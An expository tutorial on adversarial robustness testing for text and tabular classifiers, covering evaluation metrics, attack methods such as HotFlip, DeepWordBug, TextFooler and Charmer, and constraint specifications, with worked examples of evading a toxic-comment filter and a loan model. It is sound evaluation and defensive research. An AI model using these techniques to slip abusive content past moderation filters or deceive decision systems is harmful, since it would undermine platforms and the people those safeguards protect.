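# Attack-Based Robustness Testing for Text, Tabular and Other Discrete Data

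## What an attack measures when inputs are discrete

Attack-based robustness testing examines how a machine-learning model behaves when someone deliberately alters its inputs. A tester takes an input that the model handles correctly, searches for a small change that makes the model answer wrongly, and repeats the search over a whole test set. Much of the method comes from image recognition, where a change can be as small as the tester likes. Text, database records, program code and graphs are discrete, so a tester can swap a word, for example, but cannot change it by one per cent.

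Most of the models tested are classifiers. A classifier is a function $f$ that gives each input $x$ a label $f(x)$, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. The correct label is $y$. An adversarial example is an altered input $x'$, close to $x$ in some agreed sense, that the model mislabels although the correct label is still $y$. In a typical example from *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), a sentiment classifier built on the language model BERT labels "Perfect performance by the actor" as positive with 99% confidence, but "Spotless performance by the actor" as negative with 100% confidence.

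Most of the difficulty lies in defining "close in some agreed sense". Testers do this with a perturbation set $S(x)$, which contains every version of $x$ that the test permits. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) gave each word in a text a short list of similar words and let the set contain every text made by replacing each word with one from its list. Each list includes the original word, so $x$ itself belongs to $S(x)$, as it does in the formulas below.

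### Four figures and how they relate

For a test set of $n$ inputs $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$:

$$\text{clean accuracy} = \frac{\#\{i : f(x_i)=y_i\}}{n}$$

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\#\{i : f(x_i)=y_i \text{ and the attack finds } x'\in S(x_i) \text{ with } f(x')\neq y_i\}}{\#\{i : f(x_i)=y_i\}}$$

$$\text{measured robust accuracy} = \text{clean accuracy}\times(1-\text{attack success rate})$$

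$$\text{true robust accuracy} = \frac{\#\{i : f(x')=y_i \text{ for every } x'\in S(x_i)\}}{n}$$

A model with 90% clean accuracy gets 900 of 1,000 test inputs right, and the attack targets only those. If the attack success rate is 80%, it succeeds on 720 of them and leaves 180, so measured robust accuracy is 18%. A model with 60% clean accuracy and a 70% attack success rate also has a robust accuracy of 18%, which is one reason to report clean accuracy and attack success rate alongside robust accuracy.

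Papers use these names inconsistently. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, call measured robust accuracy "after-attack accuracy". Jia and colleagues reserve "robust accuracy" for the true figure, whereas Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, a study of models for tabular data, use it for the measured one. Anyone comparing "robust accuracy" across papers has to check which quantity each one reports.

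### Why the gradient does not apply directly

An attack on an image classifier usually follows the gradient. The tester picks a loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse, and computes whether slightly brightening or darkening each pixel would raise it. The tester then moves all the pixels a small step in the direction that raises the loss, pulls the result back if it has strayed too far from the original, and repeats the process from the new image. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, note that attacks on image models can reduce accuracy to zero on almost all vision tasks.

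The procedure relies on every intermediate point also being a picture. A language model turns each word into a vector, a long list of numbers, and the gradient with respect to that vector exists, but a point slightly away from "good" does not correspond to any word. Rounding it to the nearest word will often give "good" again, and the step to a different word is so long that the gradient, which describes only the immediate neighbourhood, may be misleading. Categories in records raise the same problem, since there is no value between "teacher" and "nurse" in an occupation column. With a decision tree, a common kind of model for records, the gradient is also zero almost everywhere, because the tree sorts inputs through yes-or-no tests such as "income above 30,000" and its output changes only when a value crosses a threshold.

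Attackers have three ways round this. One is to keep the gradient but use it only to rank candidate swaps. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, did this for single letters. They code each character as a row of zeros with a single one, and estimate the effect of replacing letter $a$ with letter $b$ at a given position as

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(a)}},$$

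where $J$ is the loss. One pass forward through the model and one backward give this estimate for every letter at every position, where the naive method would query the model once per candidate. The estimate can be wrong, but the attack then makes the swap in the real text, so whatever comes out is something a person could have typed. Changing "mood" to "mooP" moved one news story from World to Sci/Tech.

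The same paper offers a check on whether shifted vectors can stand in for real edits. Before any defensive training, HotFlip succeeded against the news classifier 98.16% of the time. Training the classifier on character vectors with added noise lowered that to 87.43%, and training it on real altered text lowered it to 69.32%. The comparison somewhat favours real text, because the test attack was itself a stronger version of HotFlip, but it suggests that resistance to noise in vector space only partly carries over to real edits.

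An attack can also query the model instead of using its gradient. It proposes changes, checks whether the probability of the correct label falls, keeps the promising candidates and repeats. This needs only the model's outputs, so it also works on decision trees. For tabular data, Simonetto and colleagues report that MOEVA, a genetic algorithm that combines and mutates candidate records, runs on both shallow and deep models but takes a lot of computation.

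The remaining way is continuous relaxation, which makes the input smooth for the duration of the search. Guo and colleagues replace each token (a word or piece of a word) by a probability distribution $\pi$ over the whole vocabulary and feed the model the weighted average of the token vectors,

$$\mathbf{e}(\pi)=\sum_{j}\pi_j\,\mathbf{e}(j).$$

Gradient descent can then adjust the probabilities, after which the attack samples actual tokens from the distributions. A text sampled from a blend that fools the model may not fool it, so the attack keeps sampling until the model errs or the sample limit is reached. *Knowing When to Stop* (2019) had already used the same technique, and *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026) uses a version of it, though only to compute derivatives and not to produce altered texts. Guo and colleagues report that their attack cut a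 BERT news classifier's accuracy from 94.2% to 2.5%, compared with 10.6% under BERT-Attack, an earlier query-based method. The two attacks searched different perturbation sets, so the difference cannot all be attributed to the use of gradients.

### The four parts of an attack

TextAttack, a software library built by Morris and colleagues, divides an attack into four parts, and the survey *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021) adopted the same division. The goal is the outcome that counts as success, such as any wrong label. The transformation generates candidate changes, the constraints are checks that a candidate must pass, and the search method determines which candidates to try and combine.

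The goal of TextFooler, a widely used word-substitution attack from 2019, is any wrong label. The transformation replaces a word with a neighbour in a vector space adjusted to bring synonyms together and push antonyms apart. The constraints are that the two words must have the same part of speech and a minimum similarity, and that the whole texts must also have a minimum similarity. The search method ranks the words by how much each affects the model's answer and replaces them in that order, choosing the most damaging substitute each time.

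The transformation and the constraints together fix the perturbation set. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, write it as

$$S(x)=\{\,T(x) : C_j(x,T(x)) \text{ holds for every constraint } j\,\},$$

with $T(x)$ standing for any result of the transformation. The search method has no influence on what is in the set; it affects only how much of the set the attack gets to see. A weaker constraint enlarges the set and tends to raise the attack success rate even if the search has not improved at all. Yoo and colleagues complain that new attacks often change both at once, so that nobody can tell which change did the work. TextFooler is a case in point. Its published success rate was higher than that of an earlier genetic attack, but when Morris and colleagues held the constraints constant in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples*, the genetic search came out ahead.

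A small experiment with TextAttack shows the size of the effect. Morris and colleagues trained a sentiment classifier (an LSTM, an older type of neural network for text) and ran five attacks on it. Its clean accuracy was 77.30%.

| Attack | Transformation | Search method | Measured robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Swap a word for a neighbour in vector space | Greedy, by word importance | 2.23% |
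| DeepWordBug | Insert, delete, swap or substitute characters | Greedy, by word importance | 23.46% |
| BAE | Replace a word with one that BERT predicts in its place | Greedy, by word importance | 25.51% |
| Pruthi | Typing errors, including neighbouring keys | Greedy | 59.01% |
| HotFlip (word version) | Swap words ranked by gradient | Beam search | 64.57% |

The top three rows share a goal and a general search method but differ by more than 20 percentage points, so most of that difference must come from the changes each attack permits. HotFlip uses the gradient and a more thorough search than the greedy attacks, yet it does the least damage, probably because its constraints are strict. Each of the five numbers therefore describes the classifier's robustness to one perturbation set, not its robustness in general.

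### Why the measured figure is an upper bound

Within a single perturbation set, too, the measured figure can differ from the true one, and the error runs in one direction. If an attack finds an $x'$ in $S(x)$ that the model gets wrong, the model is not robust at $x$, and no further search can change that. If the attack finds nothing, the model may be robust at $x$, or the search may have looked in the wrong places. So every input that an attack breaks counts as broken in the true figure as well, while an input that survives may belong on either side. It follows that

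$$\text{true robust accuracy} \le \text{measured robust accuracy} \le \text{clean accuracy}.$$

*Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2022) applies the same reasoning to the number of edits. If an attack finds an adversarial example within $r$ word replacements, the model's safe radius on that input must be below $r$.

The inequality is exact for the inputs in the test set, but applying it to new inputs adds ordinary sampling error. In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, Maloyan (2026) gives a version for the limit of unlimited data. Under stated assumptions and for a fixed family of attacks, one minus the attack success rate is then an upper bound on robustness.

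Trying every member of the set would close the gap, but the sets are usually far too large. A text of $W$ words with $T$ substitutes for each has $(T+1)^W-1$ altered versions, which is about $10^{19}$ for 20 words and 8 substitutes. For the film reviews that Jia and colleagues used, the median was $10^{31}$ and the maximum $10^{271}$.

Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, chose a set of changes small enough to test in full, and their results are the best evidence of how far accuracy under attack can exceed worst-case accuracy. They allowed up to three typing errors per sentence, each replacing a character with a neighbouring key, so no sentence had more than 1,436,026 versions. A classifier trained on HotFlip's adversarial examples scored 74.9% when attacked with HotFlip, but 25.8% when they tried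 every permitted version. HotFlip had missed, for example, the change from "seen" to "sern" in "you've seen them a million times". A second classifier, trained to withstand the whole set, scored 73.1% on both tests. A tester who used only HotFlip would have preferred the first classifier, even though it was far more fragile.

The gap is sometimes smaller. When Huang and colleagues allowed synonym swaps instead of typing errors, no sentence had more than 5,136 versions, and the corresponding figures for adversarial training were 76.8% and 74.6%. A tester who cannot enumerate the versions does not know whether the gap is large or small. Some models allow a certificate, which is a proof that no version in the set changes the answer on a given input. Certificates give a lower bound on robust accuracy to complement the upper bound from an attack.

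All of this assumes that the adversarial examples belong to the perturbation set, which is harder to ensure than it sounds. Yoo and colleagues found that the original versions of two well-known attacks, one genetic and one based on particle swarms, combined candidate texts without checking the result against the constraints. Jia and colleagues found a subtler fault in the genetic attack. It checked each substitution against the already altered text, so one change could permit or forbid another, and the set was hard to define. They redefined every permitted swap relative to the original sentence. For tabular records, Simonetto and colleagues count any output that breaks the dataset's rules as correctly classified, so the bound still holds.

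The declared set can also include changes that alter the correct answer. If the constraints let an attack replace "good" with "bad" in a film review, a model that switches to "negative" is right, but the test counts this as a failure. Measured robust accuracy is still an upper bound for the set as written, but it may be well below the model's accuracy on the changes that people would accept. Morris and colleagues kept TextFooler's search but tightened its constraints until human judges mostly agreed that the changes preserved meaning, and the attack success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. For a model with 90% clean accuracy, this would raise measured robust accuracy from less than 18% to more than 72%.

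### No agreed measure of "small"

Image testers mostly avoid arguing about whether an attack has changed the correct label. They limit how far pixel values may move, in total or at any one pixel, and set the limit so low that a person sees the same picture. The measure is crude, but hardly anyone would say that a change below that limit alters the correct label. Text has no equivalent limit because readers can always tell two different sentences apart, as Morris and colleagues point out in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples*. A tester therefore has to decide which visible differences do not matter.

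The number of edits does not show whether a text's meaning has been preserved. Guo and colleagues observe that inserting "not" is a single edit and can reverse a sentence, whereas a reviewer could reword half a paragraph and keep the verdict. Distance between word vectors follows meaning more closely, but a chain of close neighbours can link words with very different meanings. When Jia and colleagues treated all neighbouring words as interchangeable, along with the neighbours of those neighbours and so on, 19,122 of the 50,000 words in their vocabulary fell into one group, which included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

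Often no person looks at a tabular record, so it is unclear whose perception the measure should model. Changes to an applicant's age and income have no common unit until somebody chooses one, and even a tiny change to one column may be impossible if another column depends on it. Simonetto and colleagues regard imperceptibility as domain-specific. They used straight-line distance because it was the most established choice, and noted that nobody had compared the proposed alternatives with one another or tested them against human judgement.

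## Deciding which changes the attack may make

Discrete data has no ready-made measure of a "small" change, so a tester has to write down which changes are permitted, and should do so before running any attack. Tightening TextFooler's constraints sharply reduced its success rate, so a tester who adjusts the constraints after seeing the results can largely choose the result.

### Starting from the attacker

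The rules should follow from who would change the input and why. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked at research on defending models against small perturbations, most of it on images, and argued that it rarely had a plausible attacker in mind. They want researchers to settle some basic questions first. Does the attacker need one particular wrong answer, or will any error do? Do they know the model's internals, or can they only submit inputs and look at the answers, and how often? What can they alter, and do they choose the input they start from? The answers lead to one of five situations:

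- The attacker receives an input and may change it only in ways that nobody could detect.
- The attacker receives an input and may change it visibly, provided the content survives. Someone streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter is in this position.
- The attacker makes any input that looks genuine to a person, such as a disguise that gets past both a face-recognition camera and the guards on patrol.
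- The attacker makes any input that delivers a payload, such as a spam email with its advertisement.
- The attacker makes any input at all, like a thief trying to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition.

Gilmer and colleagues could not find a convincing real case in which an attacker needs to make an undetectable change. A vandal who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over, which is easier than painting a subtle pattern on it. Someone testing a text model therefore loses little by allowing detectable changes and asking which ones readers will tolerate.

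Which changes the attack may make depends on whether the people who see the result want it to succeed. People watching a pirated boxing match want to see it and will accept odd cropping, whereas a guard is looking for anything strange. Morris and colleagues give a similar example for text: people who download an illegal PDF know that someone has altered it and do not care as long as it still says the same thing. A student disguising a plagiarised paper, however, has to keep the grammar correct. What looks suspicious also depends on the setting, since a sentence that would pass in a small child's homework might stand out in an academic paper.

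Testers can easily overlook whether the attacker gets to choose the starting input. A spammer who must deliver one particular message has less freedom than one who will settle for any advertisement that gets through. Nearly all the defence papers that Gilmer and colleagues surveyed started from randomly drawn inputs, which suits only the spammer with a fixed message. An attacker who can choose may not need to alter anything and can instead submit ordinary inputs until the model gets one wrong. A defence that lowers clean accuracy makes this easier.

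### Four constraints on text

Morris and colleagues adapted these ideas to language and sorted the possible constraints into four kinds. They illustrated each with an altered version of Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

| Constraint | Version that breaks it | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Semantics | Shall I compare thee to a winter's day? | The meaning has changed |
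| Grammaticality | Shall I compares thee to a summer's day? | The change adds a grammatical error |
| Overlap | A version with "5umm3r's" for "summer's" and a badly garbled "compare" | Too many characters differ |
| Non-suspicion | Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day? | Shakespeare never used "gonna", so a reader may suspect tampering |

Overlap is the easiest to compute. A common measure is Levenshtein distance, the number of single characters that one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. It suits attackers who are willing to misspell words.

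Few attackers need all four constraints. In Morris and colleagues' classification, attacks that swap synonyms should satisfy all four, while attacks that misspell words need not meet the grammaticality constraint and attacks that paraphrase whole sentences need not meet the overlap constraint. The classification describes what attacks are meant to do, and the same paper's human surveys found that synonym swaps often fail to preserve meaning.

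The semantics constraint is meant to keep the correct label the same, and it usually does. Morris and colleagues describe an exception. If the task is to tell Modern English from Early Modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. Similarly, replacing a slur with the neutral name for the same group keeps most of a comment's meaning, but the comment may no longer be abusive, and letting it through a filter would then be correct. The constraint can also be needlessly strict. The "winter's day" line has a new meaning, but its correct label is still Early Modern English. Defining the constraint by the label ("the comment must still be abusive") is safer than defining it by meaning in general.

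### Four constraints on records

For tabular data, *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues, 2021) defined a language for writing constraints, which *Constrained Adaptive Attack* later used. The language covers four kinds of constraint. Immutability prevents the attacker from changing a column. Boundaries set a column's lowest and highest values, and types determine whether it holds continuous numbers, whole numbers or categories. Feature relationships restrict how the values in different columns relate to one another.

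Their main example is a dataset of loans from the American company Lending Club, where the model predicts whether a borrower will repay. It has 47 input columns, and the 2021 paper lists 94 boundaries (a minimum and a maximum for each column), 19 immutable columns and 10 relationships. One of the relationships links the instalment $I$ to the loan amount $L$, the interest rate $R$ and the term $T$:

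$$I = \frac{L\,R\,(1+R)^T}{(1+R)^T-1}$$

A loan of \$10,000 over 36 months at 1% a month has an instalment of \$332.14. If an attack raises the amount to \$12,000 and leaves the instalment unchanged, each number still looks ordinary on its own, but the record describes a loan that cannot exist, because the instalment should now be \$398.57.

The constraint language consists of rules, which are statements that an altered record either satisfies or breaks, and quantities, which are the numbers that rules compare. In the table, $A$ and $B$ stand for any rules, and $p$ and $q$ for any quantities.

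| Layer | Form | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | $A \wedge B$ | Both rules hold |
| Rule | $A \vee B$ | At least one of the rules holds |
| Rule | $p \le q$, or the same with $<$, $=$, $\ne$, $\ge$ or $>$ | A comparison between two quantities |
| Rule | $f \in \{p, q, \dots\}$ | The column takes one of the listed values |
| Quantity | $c$ | A fixed number |
| Quantity | $f$ | The value of a column in the altered record |
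| Quantity | $x_i$ | The value that column $i$ had in the original record |
| Quantity | $p+q$, $p-q$, $p\times q$ or $p/q$ | Two quantities combined by arithmetic |

A tester can build quite complicated conditions from these few forms, because $A$ and $B$ can consist of smaller rules, and $p$ and $q$ of smaller quantities.

All four types can be written this way:

- Immutability: $f_i = x_i$, so the altered value equals the original one.
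- Boundaries: $f \ge 1000 \,\wedge\, f \le 40000$ for a loan amount.
- Type: $f \in \{36, 60\}$ for a term that must be 36 or 60 months.
- Relationship: $f_1 \le f_2$, where $f_1$ is the length of a website's hostname and $f_2$ is the length of its full address.

Because the language includes $x_i$, it can also express rules that let a feature change in only one direction. For a dataset of network traffic, Simonetto and colleagues assumed that the attacker could not reduce the number of connections, which is written $f_i \ge x_i$. The language has no symbol for "if … then", but "or" can express the same rule. For example, "if the address contains 'http', it contains a slash" becomes $f_1 \le 0 \,\vee\, f_2 > 0$, where $f_1$ counts occurrences of "http" and $f_2$ counts slashes. The language also lacks powers, so the instalment formula has to be written as repeated multiplication, with a separate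 version for each permitted term.

Each rule concerns one altered record and its original, so the language cannot express a rule that compares the altered record with other people's records, such as "no two applications have the same reference number".

### Where the rules come from and how they go wrong

The column types set some of the rules, and the way engineers prepare the data for the model adds others. Models often receive a category in one-hot form, so a housing column with the values "own", "rent" and "mortgage" becomes three yes-or-no columns, exactly one of which must be "yes".

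Writing other rules requires knowledge of the field. For a malware detector, the 2021 paper treats 88 columns as immutable, based on Microsoft's description of the file format. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) note in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* that attacks of this kind typically need a domain expert to write the constraints as formulas. They add that satisfying the rules guarantees that a record could occur in reality only if the rules capture all the constraints of the domain, which is difficult to achieve.

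The remaining option is to learn the rules from data. Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues did this in *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (2021), using an algorithm by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant. The algorithm starts with every possible rule of a certain form and deletes any rule that a real record breaks. Suppose there are two yes-or-no columns and the data contain only two records, one with "no" in both columns and one with "yes" in both. The algorithm ends up with the rule that the columns must match. That rule may be true of the domain or may just reflect how few records there were.

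The same procedure can also lose true rules. For example, a network connection that uses the UDP protocol cannot carry flags from TCP, another protocol, but a single corrupted record that breaks this rule is enough to delete it. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) therefore learns "soft" rules, each of which up to 1% of the training data can break. These rules, called denial constraints, can compare a record with other records, and each lists conditions that cannot all be true at once. For example, if 100% of the links on a phishing page are empty, 20% of them cannot lead to other sites. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) also learns rules when none are specified, and lets the tester enforce some more strictly than others.

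A test can be worthless if the attack ignores the data's rules. When Simonetto and colleagues ran a standard image attack on the loan data without any rules, it fooled a neural network on 22.2% of the loans, but none of the altered records was valid. On the network traffic, it fooled the model every time, again without producing a valid record. Sheatsley and colleagues found that up to 82% of the outputs of existing attacks broke the rules the researchers had learned. They point out that a careful system could discard such inputs, so these "successes" pose no risk.

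Rules that are too strict cause the test to miss real weaknesses. Sheatsley and colleagues show that learned rules that never admit an impossible record amount to memorising the training data, so the attack can produce only records already in it. They chose the loosest rules the algorithm could learn, reasoning that the least restricted attacker is the worst case.

A missing rule lets the attack use impossible records, which can push measured robust accuracy below the model's true robust accuracy on possible records. An overly strict rule excludes some possible records, so the model looks more robust than it is.

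Ben-Tov and colleagues offer a way to check for both. Completeness is the share of real, held-out records that satisfy all the rules, and a low value means the rules are too strict. To measure soundness, they take a real record, break a relationship known to hold, and see whether the learned rules reject the result. A low value means rules are missing. The soundness check needs a handwritten list of relationships, so learning rules from data still requires an expert.

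Testers differ widely in how many rules they enforce. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a systematic review, found no widely accepted guidelines, and reported that "feasible" could mean anything from following simple structural rules to following complex domain rules. AURORA, a testing tool that Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) present in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, is at the simple end. The checks they describe keep values in range, round numbers that should be whole and make sure that each category has exactly one value, so a loan with the wrong instalment would pass them all. AURORA also gives less weight to records that have moved too far from the original, but its threshold is loose enough that a record still counts in full when every category has changed and no number has.

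### Two specifications side by side

The table shows what a tester might write for two example systems, a filter that blocks abusive comments on a news site and a model that decides on loans. The numbers are arbitrary. A dagger (†) marks each choice that reasonable people would dispute.

| | Toxic-comment filter | Loan model |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | A user who wants an abusive comment to appear | An applicant whom the model would refuse |
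| Success | The filter passes a comment that is still abusive | The model predicts repayment for a loan that will not be repaid |
| Starting inputs | Abusive comments that the filter caught last month† | Unpaid past loans that the model correctly flags† |
| Knowledge | Sees only whether a comment appears, with 50 attempts each† | Knows the model and all the rules† |
| Reader | Other users, who tolerate odd spelling† | A loan officer who checks some applications by hand |
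| May alter | Any character in the comment | Stated income, years in current job, purpose and amount of the loan† |
| Must not change | Semantics: same target, and still abusive according to two of three judges† | Immutability: interest rate, credit score and existing debts† |
| Form | Grammaticality: no requirement | Types: whole dollars, a term of 36 or 60 months, one purpose per loan |
| Fit | Non-suspicion: no requirement, so visible disguises count† | Relationships: the instalment follows the formula, and open accounts do not exceed total accounts |
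| Range | Ordinary keyboard characters only† | Boundaries: lowest and highest values in the training data† |
| Size | Overlap: at most two character edits per word, in at most three words† | Each number moves by at most 10% of its original value, and the purpose may change freely† |

Whether to allow visible disguises matters a great deal for the comment filter. Gilmer and colleagues give a reason to allow them, describing trolls who will make large and obvious changes to get objectionable images or videos onto a social network. Their paper also cites earlier work on spammers who deliberately misspelled words to get past filters. However, an obviously disguised insult might soon attract complaints and be removed. Other users would then be acting more like guards than neutral readers, and a non-suspicion constraint would make sense. The choice depends on how quickly people report comments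 on that particular site.

Starting from the comments the filter caught last month biases the test in the filter's favour. Trolls can write anything, so these comments represent only some of what the filter will face, and they exclude every abusive comment that got through unaltered. The choice of judges is also open to dispute, because people disagree about which comments are abusive even before anyone alters them.

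For the loan model, the hardest question is whether a change leaves the correct answer the same. An applicant who overstates their income is no more likely to repay, so a model that changes its decision in response has made a mistake. An applicant who asks for a smaller loan may be more likely to repay it, in which case the model is right to change its decision. A strict tester would therefore allow only false statements. A more lenient one would also allow a small reduction in the loan, on the grounds that it should not turn a refusal into an approval. The 2021 paper acknowledges the general problem that an attack always succeeds if the limit on changes is large enough, since even a genuine record from the other class then counts as adversarial.

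The attack assumes that the applicant has full knowledge of the model, following Simonetto and colleagues, whose attacker has access to the model, its parameters and the constraints. Hardly any applicant has that access, although a broker who submits hundreds of applications could learn a lot from the answers. The attack also follows them in taking boundaries from the training data, which is convenient but rules out any applicant who earns more than the highest earner in the data. The 19 columns they treat as immutable are the ones that Lending Club controls. Whether existing debts should be immutable is less clear, because an applicant could pay off a credit card the week before applying.

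The limit on the size of a change is the least settled choice, and some testers prefer to set it in money. For the loan data, Simonetto and colleagues allowed a straight-line distance of 0.2 in 2021 and 0.5 in 2024. The 2021 paper scaled every column to run from 0 to 1, so changing a yes-or-no column from 0 to 1 moves the row a distance of 1, and changing a one-hot category moves it about 1.4. A limit of 0.2 therefore rules out any change to these columns, including those that the constraints let the attacker change. The loan specification avoids this by limiting numbers and categories separately.

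## Running character-level attacks on text

The specification for the comment filter lets an attacker edit up to two characters in each of at most three words. Character edits are easy to define and count, and readers can usually still understand text that contains a few of them.

### Counting edits and candidates

An insertion adds a character, turning "Team" into "Tezam". A deletion removes one ("Tem"), a substitution replaces one ("Texm"), and a swap exchanges two adjacent characters ("Taem"). These examples come from Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*.

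Levenshtein distance counts insertions, deletions and substitutions. To compute it for two texts $S$ and $S'$, compare their first characters. If they match, drop both and carry on. If they differ, try all three operations and take the cheapest:

$$d(S,S')=\begin{cases} d(S_{2:},S'_{2:}) & \text{if } S_1=S'_1\\ 1+\min\{d(S_{2:},S'_{2:}),\,d(S_{2:},S'),\,d(S,S'_{2:})\} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

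Here $S_{2:}$ is $S$ without its first character. When one text is empty, the distance is the length of the other. "Hello" is 1 edit from "Helo" and 2 from "Haloo". A swap usually counts as 2 edits, because the definition does not include swaps as an operation.

The types of edits an attacker may make matter as well as the number. *AdaptDel* (2025), which presents a method for certifying classifiers against edits, notes that the edit distance between two strings can depend on direction. If an attacker may only delete characters, "Hello" can become "Helo" but not the reverse.

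A text of 100 characters, with an alphabet of 96 symbols, allows 100 × 95 = 9,500 substitutions, 101 × 96 = 9,696 insertions and 100 deletions, or 19,296 single edits in all. A few give the same result; for example, deleting either "l" from "Hello" leaves "Helo". A tester can try them all and learn the true robust accuracy for one edit. Two edits already give nearly 200 million combinations, and ten give roughly $10^{36}$, so beyond one or two edits the tester needs a search method instead of trying every combination.

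### HotFlip

HotFlip's estimate for a substitution, the difference between two entries of the gradient, comes from a short derivation. Join the rows of zeros and ones that code the characters into one long vector $x$. Replacing letter $a$ with letter $b$ adds to $x$ a vector $v$ that has $-1$ at the entry for $a$, $+1$ at the entry for $b$ and zeros everywhere else. If the loss $J$ were a straight line between the two texts, the change in loss would be the gradient multiplied by $v$:

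$$J(x+v)-J(x)\;\approx\;\nabla J(x)\cdot v\;=\;\frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(b)}}-\frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(a)}}$$

All the other terms are zero because the corresponding entries of $v$ are zero. If the gradient at some position is 0.2 for "d" and 0.9 for "P", the estimated gain from changing "d" to "P" is 0.7.

Ebrahimi and colleagues treat an insertion as a chain of substitutions. To turn "cat" into "chat", the attack changes "a" to "h", "t" to "a" and the blank after the word to "t", and adds up the three estimates. A deletion shifts the letters the other way. A long chain could score higher just because it adds up more estimates, so they divide the total by $\sqrt{2N}$, the Euclidean length of the combined vector for $N$ substitutions.

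HotFlip uses beam search to make several edits. At each step, it keeps the most promising altered texts, computes a new gradient for each, and extends each by one more edit. With ten texts in the beam, a step takes ten forward and ten backward passes. For the 100-character example, querying the model for every substitution in those ten texts would take about 96,000 forward passes.

HotFlip's results are now mostly of historical interest. Its target in 2017 was a character-level network that sorted news stories into four topics. With a beam of ten and a limit of 10% of the characters, HotFlip made the network misclassify more than 90% of the stories with at least 90% confidence. When 50% confidence was enough, it changed 4.18% of the characters on average. To preserve the meaning, Ebrahimi and colleagues also barred any edit that produced a word in the model's vocabulary. This seems to have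 worked, since the median accuracy of human readers fell only from 87.49% on the original stories to 85.71% on the altered ones.

HotFlip needs a gradient for each character, which most current language models cannot supply because they take larger units as input.

### DeepWordBug

DeepWordBug, the attack that Gao and colleagues introduced, needs only the model's output scores. It first looks for the words that matter most and then misspells them. Gao and colleagues tried four ways of scoring a word $x_i$ in a text of $n$ words, where $F$ is the model's prediction score:

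| Score | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Replace-1 | $F(x_1,\dots,x_n)$ minus the same with $x_i$ replaced by "unknown" |
| Temporal head | $F(x_1,\dots,x_i)-F(x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$ |
| Temporal tail | $F(x_i,\dots,x_n)-F(x_{i+1},\dots,x_n)$ |
| Combined | Temporal head $+\;\lambda\,\times$ temporal tail, with a weight $\lambda$ that the tester sets |

The attack then works down the ranking, making one random edit in each word until it reaches the edit limit. It does not compare different misspellings of a word, which was unnecessary against the word-based models of the time. Those models looked up each word in a dictionary and gave every missing word the same "unknown" vector, so almost any misspelling erased the word. Gao and colleagues found that the type of edit made little difference, except that swaps did worse because each counted as two edits toward the limit.

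With a limit of 30 edits, DeepWordBug cut the accuracy of a word-based LSTM on news stories from 90.5% to 24.8%, and that of a character-based network from 90.0% to 30.8%. But the stories averaged only about 41 words, so an attack that edits one letter per word can misspell nearly three-quarters of the words in an average story. Gao and colleagues emphasize a more favorable example, spam emails averaging 190 words, where 30 words are only 16% of the text. Vijayaraghavan (2019), in *Generating Black-Box Adversarial Examples for Text Classifiers Using a Deep Reinforced Model*, objected that too many misspellings can destroy a text's meaning.

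Misspelling randomly chosen words left the LSTM with 89.3% accuracy on the news stories, which Gao and colleagues take as evidence that their scores find the important words. But if both attacks misspelled 30 of about 41 words, they must have hit many of the same ones, so such a large difference in accuracy is also hard to explain.

### Charmer

Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, argue that the importance of a word is a poor guide to which character to change. Their attack, Charmer, scores character positions and rescores them after every edit:

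1. Add an empty slot before, between and after the characters, so that 100 characters give 201 slots. Filling an empty slot is an insertion, emptying a full one is a deletion, and changing its contents is a substitution.
2. Put a space in each slot in turn, or remove the space if the slot already holds one. Each time, record the loss, which is the highest score of any wrong label minus the score of the right one.
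3. Keep the 20 slots with the highest loss, and try every symbol and a deletion in each. With 96 symbols this gives 20 × 97 = 1,940 texts.
4. Keep the text with the highest loss. Stop if the model now gets it wrong, and otherwise go back to step 2 until the edit limit.

Each edit takes about 2,100 queries instead of more than 19,000. A faster version keeps only one slot and needs about 300. Both versions are greedy, so they can miss pairs of edits that work only together.

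Abad Rocamora and colleagues allowed Charmer 20 edits on news stories and 10 on shorter texts, and ran DeepWordBug with its default settings. The table gives attack success rates, with the average edit distance in brackets.

| Model | Task | DeepWordBug | Charmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | News topic | 60.51% (11.75) | 98.51% (3.68) |
| BERT | Film-review sentiment | 81.39% (3.74) | 100% (1.47) |
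| Llama 2-Chat 7B | Film-review sentiment | 50.82% (5.24) | 95.47% (2.55), fast version |

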